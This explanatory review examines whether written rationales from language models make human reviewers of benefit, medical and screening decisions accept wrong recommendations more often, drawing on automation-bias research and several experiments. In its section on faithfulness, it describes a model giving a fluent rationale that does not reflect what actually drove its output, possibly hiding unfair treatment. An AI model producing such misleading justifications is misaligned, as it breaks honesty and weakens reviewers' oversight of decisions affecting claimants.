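# Fluent AI-written rationales and overreliance by human reviewers

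## What is a reviewer supposed to do with an AI-written rationale, and what counts as overreliance?

Large language models can read a case file, recommend a decision and explain the recommendation in a written rationale. Some employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use them this way, with a human reviewer who reads the output and then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Researchers call it overreliance when the reviewer accepts an incorrect recommendation. A written rationale might make overreliance rarer, because it gives the reviewer something to check, but it might also make it more common, because a well-written case for a decision is easy to agree with. Psychologists were studying the underlying problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

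### One claim, from documents to decision

In an invented example, a woman applies to her city for a housing allowance. The rule, also invented, is that a household qualifies if its income averaged less than €1,900 a month over the last three months. She uploads her tenancy agreement, payslips and bank statements. Her wages are €1,750 a month. Her sister also sent her €1,200 in the second month, and a signed note on the last page of the upload records that this was a loan.

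The model counts the €1,200 transfer as income. Added to wages of €5,250 and spread over three months, this makes €2,150 a month, so the model recommends "reject". The rationale has three tidy paragraphs, with the rule correctly stated, each deposit and its date, the division, and a remark that no exemption applies. It contains only one error, but the decision depends on it.

A caseworker opens the file and sees the recommendation and the rationale first, with the documents a click away. The city will refuse the woman's allowance unless the caseworker overrides the recommendation. Reading only the rationale will not help her much, since its arithmetic is correct and it does not mention the sister's note.

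*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the claim that the main objective of human oversight is to mitigate risk. On that account, the caseworker's job is to make harmful decisions rarer than they would be without her. She can do this by correctly reading what the model misread, or by knowing things about claimants that no document contains, such as that relatives often lend each other rent money. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) mention another reason for keeping a person in the process, which is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision.

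A reviewer can serve one of these two reasons without serving the other. A caseworker who accepts everything unread still puts a responsible name on the file, but she does nothing to reduce risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made much the same point in a briefing on human oversight. It said that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability for the system (EDPS, 2025). The law has separate tests for what counts as human review.

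A reviewer who sees only the word "reject" has to redo the assessment or take it on faith, but a rationale gives her reasons she can check. If it lists the €1,200 as income, she can check whether it was income in a minute or two. In principle, this reduces her review from the whole file to a few claims. But the rationale points her only to the claims the model made. It doesn't mention the note on the last page, so she will find that only if she searches the file herself.

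### Persuasive, true, or faithful

People who call a rationale good may mean that it is persuasive and makes the reviewer more willing to accept the recommendation. They may mean that its facts and rules are right for the case and support the decision. Or they may mean that it is faithful, the usual technical term for reflecting how the model actually reached its output.

The housing rationale is persuasive but false on the one point that matters. Nobody can tell from the text whether it is faithful. If the model did treat the loan as income and output "reject" for that reason, the rationale faithfully records a mistake. A caseworker who spots the mistake then also learns where the system goes wrong and can look for loans in other files. But something else in the file, such as the woman's address, may have driven the output, and the model may have written the income paragraph to justify it.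 In that case, correcting the income figure fixes this claim but leaves the cause of the error in place for the next one.

A rationale can also be true but unfaithful, meaning that its reasons are accurate but are not what led the model to its decision. That may be tolerable for a single claim, because the decision is right and the stated reasons support it. It is much less tolerable across thousands of claims if the model's actual basis for deciding treats some groups of people worse than others, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time, each with a plausible reason, has little chance of noticing.

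*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) suggests that readers are poor judges of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. The study used difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that one model, DeepSeek R1, had answered. Some participants saw R1's reasoning trace, the running text that such models generate before they answer. Others saw a justification that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Participants rated 83.0% of the justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% of the traces, even though V3 had not produced the answers. There were only 25 people per condition, and raw traces are long and messy, so readability may explain much of the gap. But participants were supposed to be rating insight into the model, not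 readability. The traces may not be faithful either, since the paper cites several studies in which such traces failed to match what the model was computing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect contrary evidence. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and divided the errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. A caseworker who signs off the housing refusal makes a commission error.

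An experiment by Skitka in *Automation*, a report for NASA, indicates the size of the effect. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate, so the right answer was on the screen every time.

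Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An aid can therefore raise the total score even when people fail to catch its mistakes, and the total alone does not show those failures. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

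Concern about overreliance is older than the term. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants where automatic controls ran the plant and the operator monitored the controls. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

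The deeper part of the problem is that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a computer can take more factors into account, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two differ.

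The half-hour limit on attention is only a loose analogy for the caseworker's situation. Unlike someone watching a quiet dial, she has to decide every file, and she can take ten minutes over one if her employer lets her. The question of whose judgement should stand applies to her almost unchanged, and so does a requirement that Bainbridge drew from it. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the steps to find where they disagree. A language model's rationale may appear to meet this requirement without doing so, because the requirement concerns how the computer decides. The model can write out steps that a caseworker can follow without having decided by those steps.

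### Measuring what reviewers accept

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gathers definitions of overreliance from several fields. In all of them, a person adopts a system's output when it is wrong, or delegates to the system when that is undesirable. The paper distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. The two are related but can diverge, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Skitka's students are one example. Another would be a caseworker who has a low opinion of the model but relies on it because she has forty files to close by five o'clock.

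Two rates describe the behaviour of a reviewer who either accepts or overrides each recommendation. Acceptance when right (H) is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and acceptance when wrong (F) is the share of incorrect ones that the reviewer accepts. A high F is overreliance, and a low H is underreliance. Discernment is H minus F, in percentage points. It is zero for a reviewer who accepts everything, since both rates are 100%, and for one who decides by tossing a coin, since both are 50%.

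These rates don't measure whether the advice changed the reviewer's decision. A caseworker who accepts a model's recommendation to refuse a claim might have refused it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two alternatives that require the person's own answer first. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their initial answer for the advice. The weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is how far people move from their initial answer toward the advice. If a reviewer first sets a repair at €1,000, sees a recommendation of €2,000 and settles on €1,500, the weight is 0.5. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also uses switches, counting a switch to a wrong suggestion as overtrust and a refusal to switch to a right one as undertrust.

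The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews, and looked only at cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. People accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time, so underreliance was the larger problem in these cases. H can still be high over all files, because most acceptances happen where the person and the system agree from the start. Many offices, though, show reviewers the recommendation before they have formed a view. These offices have no first answer to compare with, so they can only measure H and F over all files.

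Written rationales make overreliance even harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to record when a user agrees with a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, or the reverse. Both can happen in the housing case. The caseworker might reject the income figure and still refuse the application because the tenancy agreement has expired. A count of acceptances would not distinguish her from a colleague who read nothing. The measures also assume that somebody knows the correct decision, which is reasonable for an income test but less so for a judgement about, say, a job applicant's promise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the detection of errors, including unfair outputs, and note that anyone measuring the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

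### A thousand files

In a hypothetical office, a model recommends one of two possible decisions on each of 1,000 files and is right on 900 of them. Without a rationale, reviewers accept 80% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the incorrect ones. With a rationale, they accept 90% and 70%.

Without the rationale, reviewers accept 720 of the 900 correct recommendations and override 50 of the 100 incorrect ones. Each file has only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right one. Reviewers therefore decide 770 files correctly and let 50 wrong recommendations pass. With the rationale, they accept 810 correct recommendations and override 30 incorrect ones, so they decide 840 files correctly but let 70 wrong recommendations pass.

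| Invented example | No reviewer | Reviewer, no rationale | Reviewer with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 900: correct final decisions | 900 | 770 | 840 |
| Model right on 900: wrong recommendations that pass | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Model right on 900: mistaken overrides | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Model right on 600: correct final decisions | 600 | 680 | 660 |
| Model right on 600: wrong recommendations that pass | 400 | 200 | 280 |
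| Model right on 600: mistaken overrides | 0 | 120 | 60 |

With the rationale, the reviewers became worse at their job. They let through 20 more errors, and their discernment fell from 30 points to 20. An office that tracked only its overall accuracy would still call the rationale a success, because the total number of correct decisions rose by 70.

The rationale helps only because the model is right so often. If the same reviewers used a model that was right on 600 files, the rationale would lower the number of correct decisions from 680 to 660. It raises acceptance of correct recommendations by 10 percentage points and acceptance of incorrect ones by 20. If p is the share of files on which the model is right, these effects cancel when 10p = 20(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The rationale therefore increases the number of correct decisions when the model's accuracy is above two-thirds and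 reduces it when accuracy is below that, even though the reviewers behave the same way in both cases.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, gives a more careful description of what changed. In this theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how sound the recommendation is, and the reviewer accepts the recommendation if that impression clears a threshold. Correct recommendations make better impressions on average than incorrect ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reviewer's decisions can then change in two ways. The two sets can move apart or together, which makes correct and incorrect recommendations easier or harder to tell apart. Or the threshold can drop while the impressions stay the same, so that the reviewer accepts both correct and incorrect recommendations more often.

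The measure of telling apart is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the averages of the two sets in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it for people who work with a decision aid, and at a d′ of zero they cannot distinguish the two at all. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% roughly −1. Without the rationale d′ is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. With it, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76.

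That is a modest fall, and it suggests that most of the change in the example lies in the threshold. A check confirms it. Had d′ stayed at 0.84 while reviewers relaxed until H reached 90%, F would have gone to about 67%. So of the 20-point rise in acceptance when wrong, some 17 points come from saying yes more readily and only about 3 from a poorer ability to tell the cases apart. The same check shows a limit of discernment as a measure. It would have fallen from 30 points to 23 on the threshold alone, which is a reason to look at d′ as well. (The exact split rests on the textbook assumption that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width.)

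Berger and colleagues call accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice a "false alarm", which is the convention used above. Langer and colleagues count detected errors, so for them a hit would be a justified override. The value of d′ is the same under both conventions.

### What review is for

The table's no-reviewer column illustrates Bainbridge's puzzle. When the model is right on 900 files, the office would get 900 correct decisions without any reviewers. Reviewers who see no rationale catch 50 errors but wrongly override 180 correct recommendations. With a rationale, they catch 30 and wrongly override 90. A reviewer who catches half of such a model's errors must override fewer than one in 18 of its correct recommendations to improve on the model alone.

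One response is that some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are refusals of benefits. Accepting a wrong one leaves an entitled person without money, while overriding a right one pays somebody who is not entitled. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is less than three times as bad as a wrongful payment, having no reviewer is the best option in the table. Between three and four and a half times as bad, the best option is a reviewer with the rationale. Beyond that, it is a reviewer without the rationale, because the rationale leads to 20 extra wrongful refusals, which then outweigh the 90 wrongful payments it prevents. Whether the rationale helps therefore depends partly on how bad the office judges each kind of error to be, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

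Another response is that the office can't be sure the model is 90% accurate. That figure may come from last year's claims, or from an average that hides one type of claim on which the model does badly. If the model is only 60% accurate on some group of files, the same reviewers add 80 correct decisions per thousand without the rationale and 60 with it. On this view, review lowers accuracy when the model does well and raises it when the model does badly. It helps only to the extent that reviewers can tell bad recommendations from good ones, which is why F matters much more than its small share of the files would suggest.

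### Why "false trust" depends on the model

Palod and colleagues report a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A claimant or a manager might well want to know this share, but it can mislead as a measure of the reviewer because it also depends on how often the model errs. In the invented example, reviewers with a rationale accept 880 recommendations from the better model, and 70 of those are wrong, a false trust of 8%. From the weaker model they accept 820, of which 280 are wrong, so false trust rises to 34% even though the reviewers have not changed. A person who accepts every recommendation unread from a model that errs once in a hundred files has a false trust of 1%.

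False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall while reviewers accept more errors, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. This happened in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where exactly half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the incorrect answers, while those who also read a one-sided justification accepted 58.0%. But false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, because acceptance of correct answers rose by more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that such explanations increase false trust over the baseline, although they concede in a footnote that the group without explanations had the highest rate.

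## What happens when a rationale is added to a recommendation?

Researchers test the effect of a rationale by showing people the same recommendations with and without one, including some recommendations that are wrong. Bansal and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), to test whether people working with an AI system do better when it explains itself. Language models did not yet commonly write the rationales. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) write in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the explanations in this experiment raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice.

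Later experiments, most of which used rationales from language models, have had largely similar results, but the effects are modest and hard to detect in some tasks.

### Hard trivia questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. To get a rationale for a wrong answer, they asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. Every participant saw right and wrong answers in four forms: the answer alone, the answer with a one-paragraph rationale, the answer with three links to web pages, and the answer with both. Participants could open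 the links but not search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether they had answered correctly.

Without links, the rationale raised acceptance of Theta's correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Half of Theta's answers were correct, so the share of correct final answers rose from 44.5% to 47.7%.

Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, with or without a rationale. This is because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right, so the wrong answer tended to be the one that sounded plausible. Discernment was therefore negative, at −11 points without the rationale and about −5 with it. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rationale's effects on right and wrong answers, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. They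 conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and note that a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues found the same.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rationales averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong answers.

Participants also asked fewer follow-up questions when Theta gave a rationale. They wrote one down 65.3% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without a rationale, and 27.6% of the time when it gave a wrong answer with one. In an office, this could matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in acceptance, because caseworkers often catch mistakes by asking questions, such as whether a large deposit was really income.

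The study's design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in practice. The same people saw answers with and without reasons, so the unexplained answers may have looked suspicious by comparison. In written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Without that contrast, reviewers whose system never gives reasons might accept its recommendations more readily than these participants accepted unexplained ones.

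### Links and contradictions

Unlike the rationale, links alone raised acceptance of right answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%, while lowering acceptance of wrong ones, from 78.2% to 68.2%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, rose from −11 points to +5. With both links and a rationale, participants accepted 79.9% of right answers and 76.9% of wrong ones.

So adding the rationale removed most of the protection that the links had provided. Whether it is worth adding depends on how often the model is right, as in the thousand-file example. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that, without links, the rationale increases the number of correct answers if the model is right more than about 29% of the time. With links, the threshold is about 57%.

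Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the links closed and 19.5% when Theta offered none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because those who did were already being more careful. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which can't be assumed of every system that cites sources.

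Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but also gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory rationales, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers when no rationale was given.

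A contradiction therefore helped, but less than one might hope, given that it was in a single short paragraph and took only rough division to spot. The comparison is also loose, because the researchers did not plant the contradictions and those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. A rationale can also be internally consistent and still be wrong, as the housing rationale was.

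### More persuasive wording

If rationales work by persuading people, people should accept recommendations more often when the rationale is more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a class, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each prediction, they saw a short table of facts, such as study time or level of education, and GPT-4o's prediction. The model was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt.

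One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether the decision was correct.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but reliance (how often people went along with the prediction) did. Only the neutral rationale raised reliance significantly above its level with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive rationale came close (p < 0.09), and the effect tapered off with the extremely persuasive one. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that stronger persuasion would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. They suggest that participants may not have found the extreme versions convincing. Those versions did contain exaggerated and manipulative language, and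 people took much longer to decide after reading them.

It is slightly puzzling that reliance rose and accuracy didn't. If a model is right 70% of the time and reviewers accept 10 percentage points more of its predictions, right and wrong alike, they gain 7 points of correct decisions and lose 3. The extra acceptances may have fallen disproportionately on wrong predictions. One analysis gives this some support, because acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. But Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis, and they show the split only in a graph. Alternatively, accuracy may have risen slightly, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

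The task also gave a rationale little chance to help. Nothing in a student's record settles whether the student passed, and it held no equivalent of the sister's note that a careful reader might find, so the model could only give reasons why a pass was likely or unlikely.

### Doctors and medical students

People with relevant training might be harder to sway than online participants guessing at trivia. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 written cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive the advice with or without clinical reasons. The model was right in about 73% of cases. Better answers earned more money for the students and for a patient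 charity.

This gave 3,855 decisions. In their abstract, Khanna and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Accuracy here means the probability that a student gave to the correct diagnosis, not the rate at which students accepted the advice. In the paper's detailed results, accuracy rises from 87.4% to 93.7% with correct advice and falls from 14.3% to 9.4% with wrong advice, though the accompanying text gives these changes as 6.0 and 4.4 points. They also claim an overall gain of 3.2 points, which fits the detailed results, whereas the abstract's figures would imply a gain of only about 2. The direction is the same in every version, but the exact sizes need some caution, especially as this is a working paper.

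Comparing students' first opinions with their later ones separates the effect of the rationale from that of the recommendation. In cases where the model was wrong, students who began with the correct diagnosis first assigned it an average of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without reasons and to 21.3% after wrong advice with reasons. The recommendation alone therefore lowered the average by about 44 points, and the rationale lowered it by about 14 more.

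The rationale had just as strong an effect when the advice was correct. Among students who began with a wrong diagnosis and then got correct advice, those who saw a rationale gave the correct diagnosis 88.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those who did not.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students were treating the model as being. They started from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability p, and a system that is right with probability μ then recommends it, the new probability should be

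pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

where the 4 spreads the system's errors evenly over the other diagnoses. A student with no idea gives each diagnosis 20%, and if μ is 73% the formula yields 73% for the recommended one. If such a student instead moves to 88%, she is treating the system as though it were right 88% of the time.

By this measure, students who were given no reasons treated correct advice as if it came from a system that is right 83.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for students who were given reasons. For wrong advice, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. The rationale raised students' apparent trust by roughly the same amount in both cases, which resembles the lower acceptance threshold in the signal-detection example.

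*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and visual explanations of AI suggestions. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays with an AI suggestion such as "pneumonia" and judged whether the finding was present. For a quarter of the cases, they saw only the suggestion. For the rest, they also saw a written rationale, a saliency map (a heat map of the image regions that weighed most in the prediction), or both. The AI was right 70% of the time. It was a specialised vision model trained on radiologists' reports to write rationales, not a general-purpose language model.

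Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the saliency map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Neither of those comparisons is with the bare suggestion, which is the one that matters most here. Kayser and colleagues report a significant increase over no explanation only when the advice was wrong but the rationale contained a fair amount of correct information. In these cases, participants who saw the text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. A rationale seems to mislead most when it accurately describes real features of the image but supports the wrong diagnosis.

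Text also made people more forgiving of bad explanations. When the advice was right but the explanation contained a lot of errors, participants who saw text were more accurate than those who saw a saliency map, because they agreed with the AI anyway. This suggests that they did not give much weight to the text's content. Participants still ranked the text display highest on average, and they thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made the predictions for both.

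The most encouraging result came from showing text and map together. When the explanation was as good as the advice, so that right advice came with sound reasons and wrong advice with poor ones, people who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither. When the quality of the explanation and the advice did not match, the combination tended to lower accuracy, and a reviewer cannot know in advance which kind of case she has.

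### Car prices and nurse rosters

Mishra and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.1, and an everyday task. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience buying or assessing used cars, but were not dealers. Each participant saw 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

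Half of the participants saw a written rationale with the model's advice. They accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% among the others, a significant difference. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% among the others, but this difference was not significant. Overall accuracy was 2.9 points higher with the rationale, a significant gain on the preregistered one-sided test.

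With a rationale, reviewers accepted more correct recommendations and caught about as many errors, which is what an office would want. But each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in overrides.

The figures also pool two versions of the display. Half of the participants in each group saw the overall advice plus two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The comparison is simpler among those who saw only the overall advice. For them, the rationale raised acceptance of correct advice from about 68% to 72% and acceptance of incorrect advice from about 56% to 60%. Mishra and colleagues warn against interpreting the gain as better discernment, because the rationale's effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice.

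The separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but they also reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. When the photographs and the specifications supported the same conclusion, participants treated the agreement as confirmation, although the model was right no more often in those cases than in the others.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest of the studies and the only one in which acceptance clearly did not change. The participants were 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers who draw up rosters as part of their job. Using a prototype, each considered six suggested changes to a shift plan with reasons and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their confidence in their decisions hardly changed either.

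The experiment had only 16 participants, so its result can't rule out effects as large as those in the other experiments. The suggestions came from fixed rules, and each reason was a phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing" rather than three fluent paragraphs. The researchers also did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so we know only whether people accepted them.

Eye tracking showed that when the suggestions came with reasons, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and a smaller share looking at the shift plan (63.5%, down from 71.2%). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan. This is a worry for review because the plan is where a planner would notice that a suggestion makes no sense. Two reviewers may accept the same number of recommendations after looking at different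 things.

### Comparing the experiments

The table gives the results without and with a written rationale. The figures for Kim and colleagues are for answers without links, and those for Mishra and colleagues combine both versions of the display.

| Experiment | People and task | Source of advice, and how often it was right | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
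| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults, hard trivia | GPT-4o, 50% | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | 44.5% → 47.7% |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 online participants, exam results and incomes | GPT-4o, about 67–76% | Shown only in a graph | Shown only in a graph | No significant change |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students, written cases | GPT-4o, 73% | Not measured | Not measured | 87.4% → 93.7% with right advice, 14.3% → 9.4% with wrong |
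| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students, chest X-rays | Specialised vision model, 70% | Higher than with other displays if the reasons were poor | Higher than with no explanation if the reasons were fairly sound | No significant change overall |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 people with car-buying experience, used-car prices | GPT-5.1, 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | Up 2.9 points |
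| Rollwagen and colleagues | 16 nurses and ward managers, shift plans | Fixed rules, not scored | 4.44 → 4.50 of six suggestions, right or wrong | Not separated | Not scored |

In most of these experiments, the rationale made people more willing to accept the advice. Its effect on discernment, their ability to tell good advice from bad, is less clear. The gap between acceptance of correct and incorrect advice widened by about 6 points in Kim and colleagues' figures and by about 2 in Mishra and colleagues', but neither team found a significant difference between the rationale's effects on accepting correct and incorrect advice. Discernment seems to have worsened in Marusich and colleagues' exploratory analysis. A possible exception is Palod and colleagues' small experiment, in which one-sided justifications widened the gap from about 6 points to 16. Overall, there is little evidence that text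 alone improves discernment, though it would be too strong to claim that rationales generally damage it.

Most of the models are now dated. Three of the six experiments used GPT-4o, and only Mishra and colleagues used a model from the GPT-5 generation. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write rationales from the same prompts and judged the texts similar enough that they did not expect a substantially different pattern, but they did not test the new rationales on people. A stronger model will usually be right more often, so accepting more of its recommendations does less harm on average, but its remaining errors could be harder to spot.

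The participants are also imperfect stand-ins for reviewers. The trivia, prediction and car-price experiments used lay people. Among the other participants, only the hospital roster planners were doing something close to their ordinary work, and their study had the least statistical power. None of the six experiments involved benefits claims, loans or job applications.

Another problem with counting the gains in accuracy as a success for human review is that participants often did no better than the advice alone. In the car-price experiment, accepting all the advice unread would have scored 75%, while participants scored about 62% without the rationale and 65% with it. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, about seven in ten participants did no better than the model's predictions alone. Where the rationale improved accuracy, it did so mainly by discouraging people from overriding correct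 advice. As in the thousand-file example, an office could get more of that benefit by having no reviewer at all. People with a rationale also caught slightly fewer wrong recommendations in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues, although the drop in the car-price experiment was not significant. The exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests the same.

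## Does review become perfunctory under a real workload?

Participants in the experiments described above judged between eight and 80 cases each, and nobody's loan, benefit or treatment depended on their answers. An office reviewer receives new cases every day and has a manager who notices when the backlog grows. Under that pressure, careful review could become perfunctory, meaning that the reviewer still formally decides but no longer examines the case independently. The closest test so far is a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures with up to $1 million in funding.

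### Screening entries for a competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment with 48 real entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners were 72 experts, who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and 156 members of its wider community. They used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each entry was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning that facts in the application could settle them, and others called for personal judgement.

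In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 recommend "pass" or "fail" for every entry and name the criteria that each failing entry did not meet. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total.

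Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the model than screeners who had none. (The 2025 conference abstract gives "19%", but the working-paper abstract, reproduced by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), gives percentage points.) This difference does not measure the effect of the rationale, because it combines both kinds of AI help. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary from August 2026, gives the underlying rates. Screeners who never saw the recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, and those who did see them agreed roughly 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, so most of the rise came from the recommendation itself.

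The rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. In their early analysis, Lane and colleagues found that screeners given a rationale complied 12 points more often when the model recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion. The rationale made no difference when the model recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. Experts and community members responded in much the same way.

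The researchers' account of decision quality has changed between versions. In 2025, they reported that both AI conditions led to better decisions than unaided screening, and that adding a rationale to the bare recommendation did not improve quality further. The newest abstract is for a talk that one of them, Charles Ayoubi, is due to give in November 2026 in the TECHNIS webinar series. In it, the bare recommendation still improves decisions but the recommendation with a rationale does not, even though people comply with it more. The rationale adds nothing to the bare recommendation in either version, but the versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI. On that question, the later analysis should probably count for more because it is the researchers' own revision.

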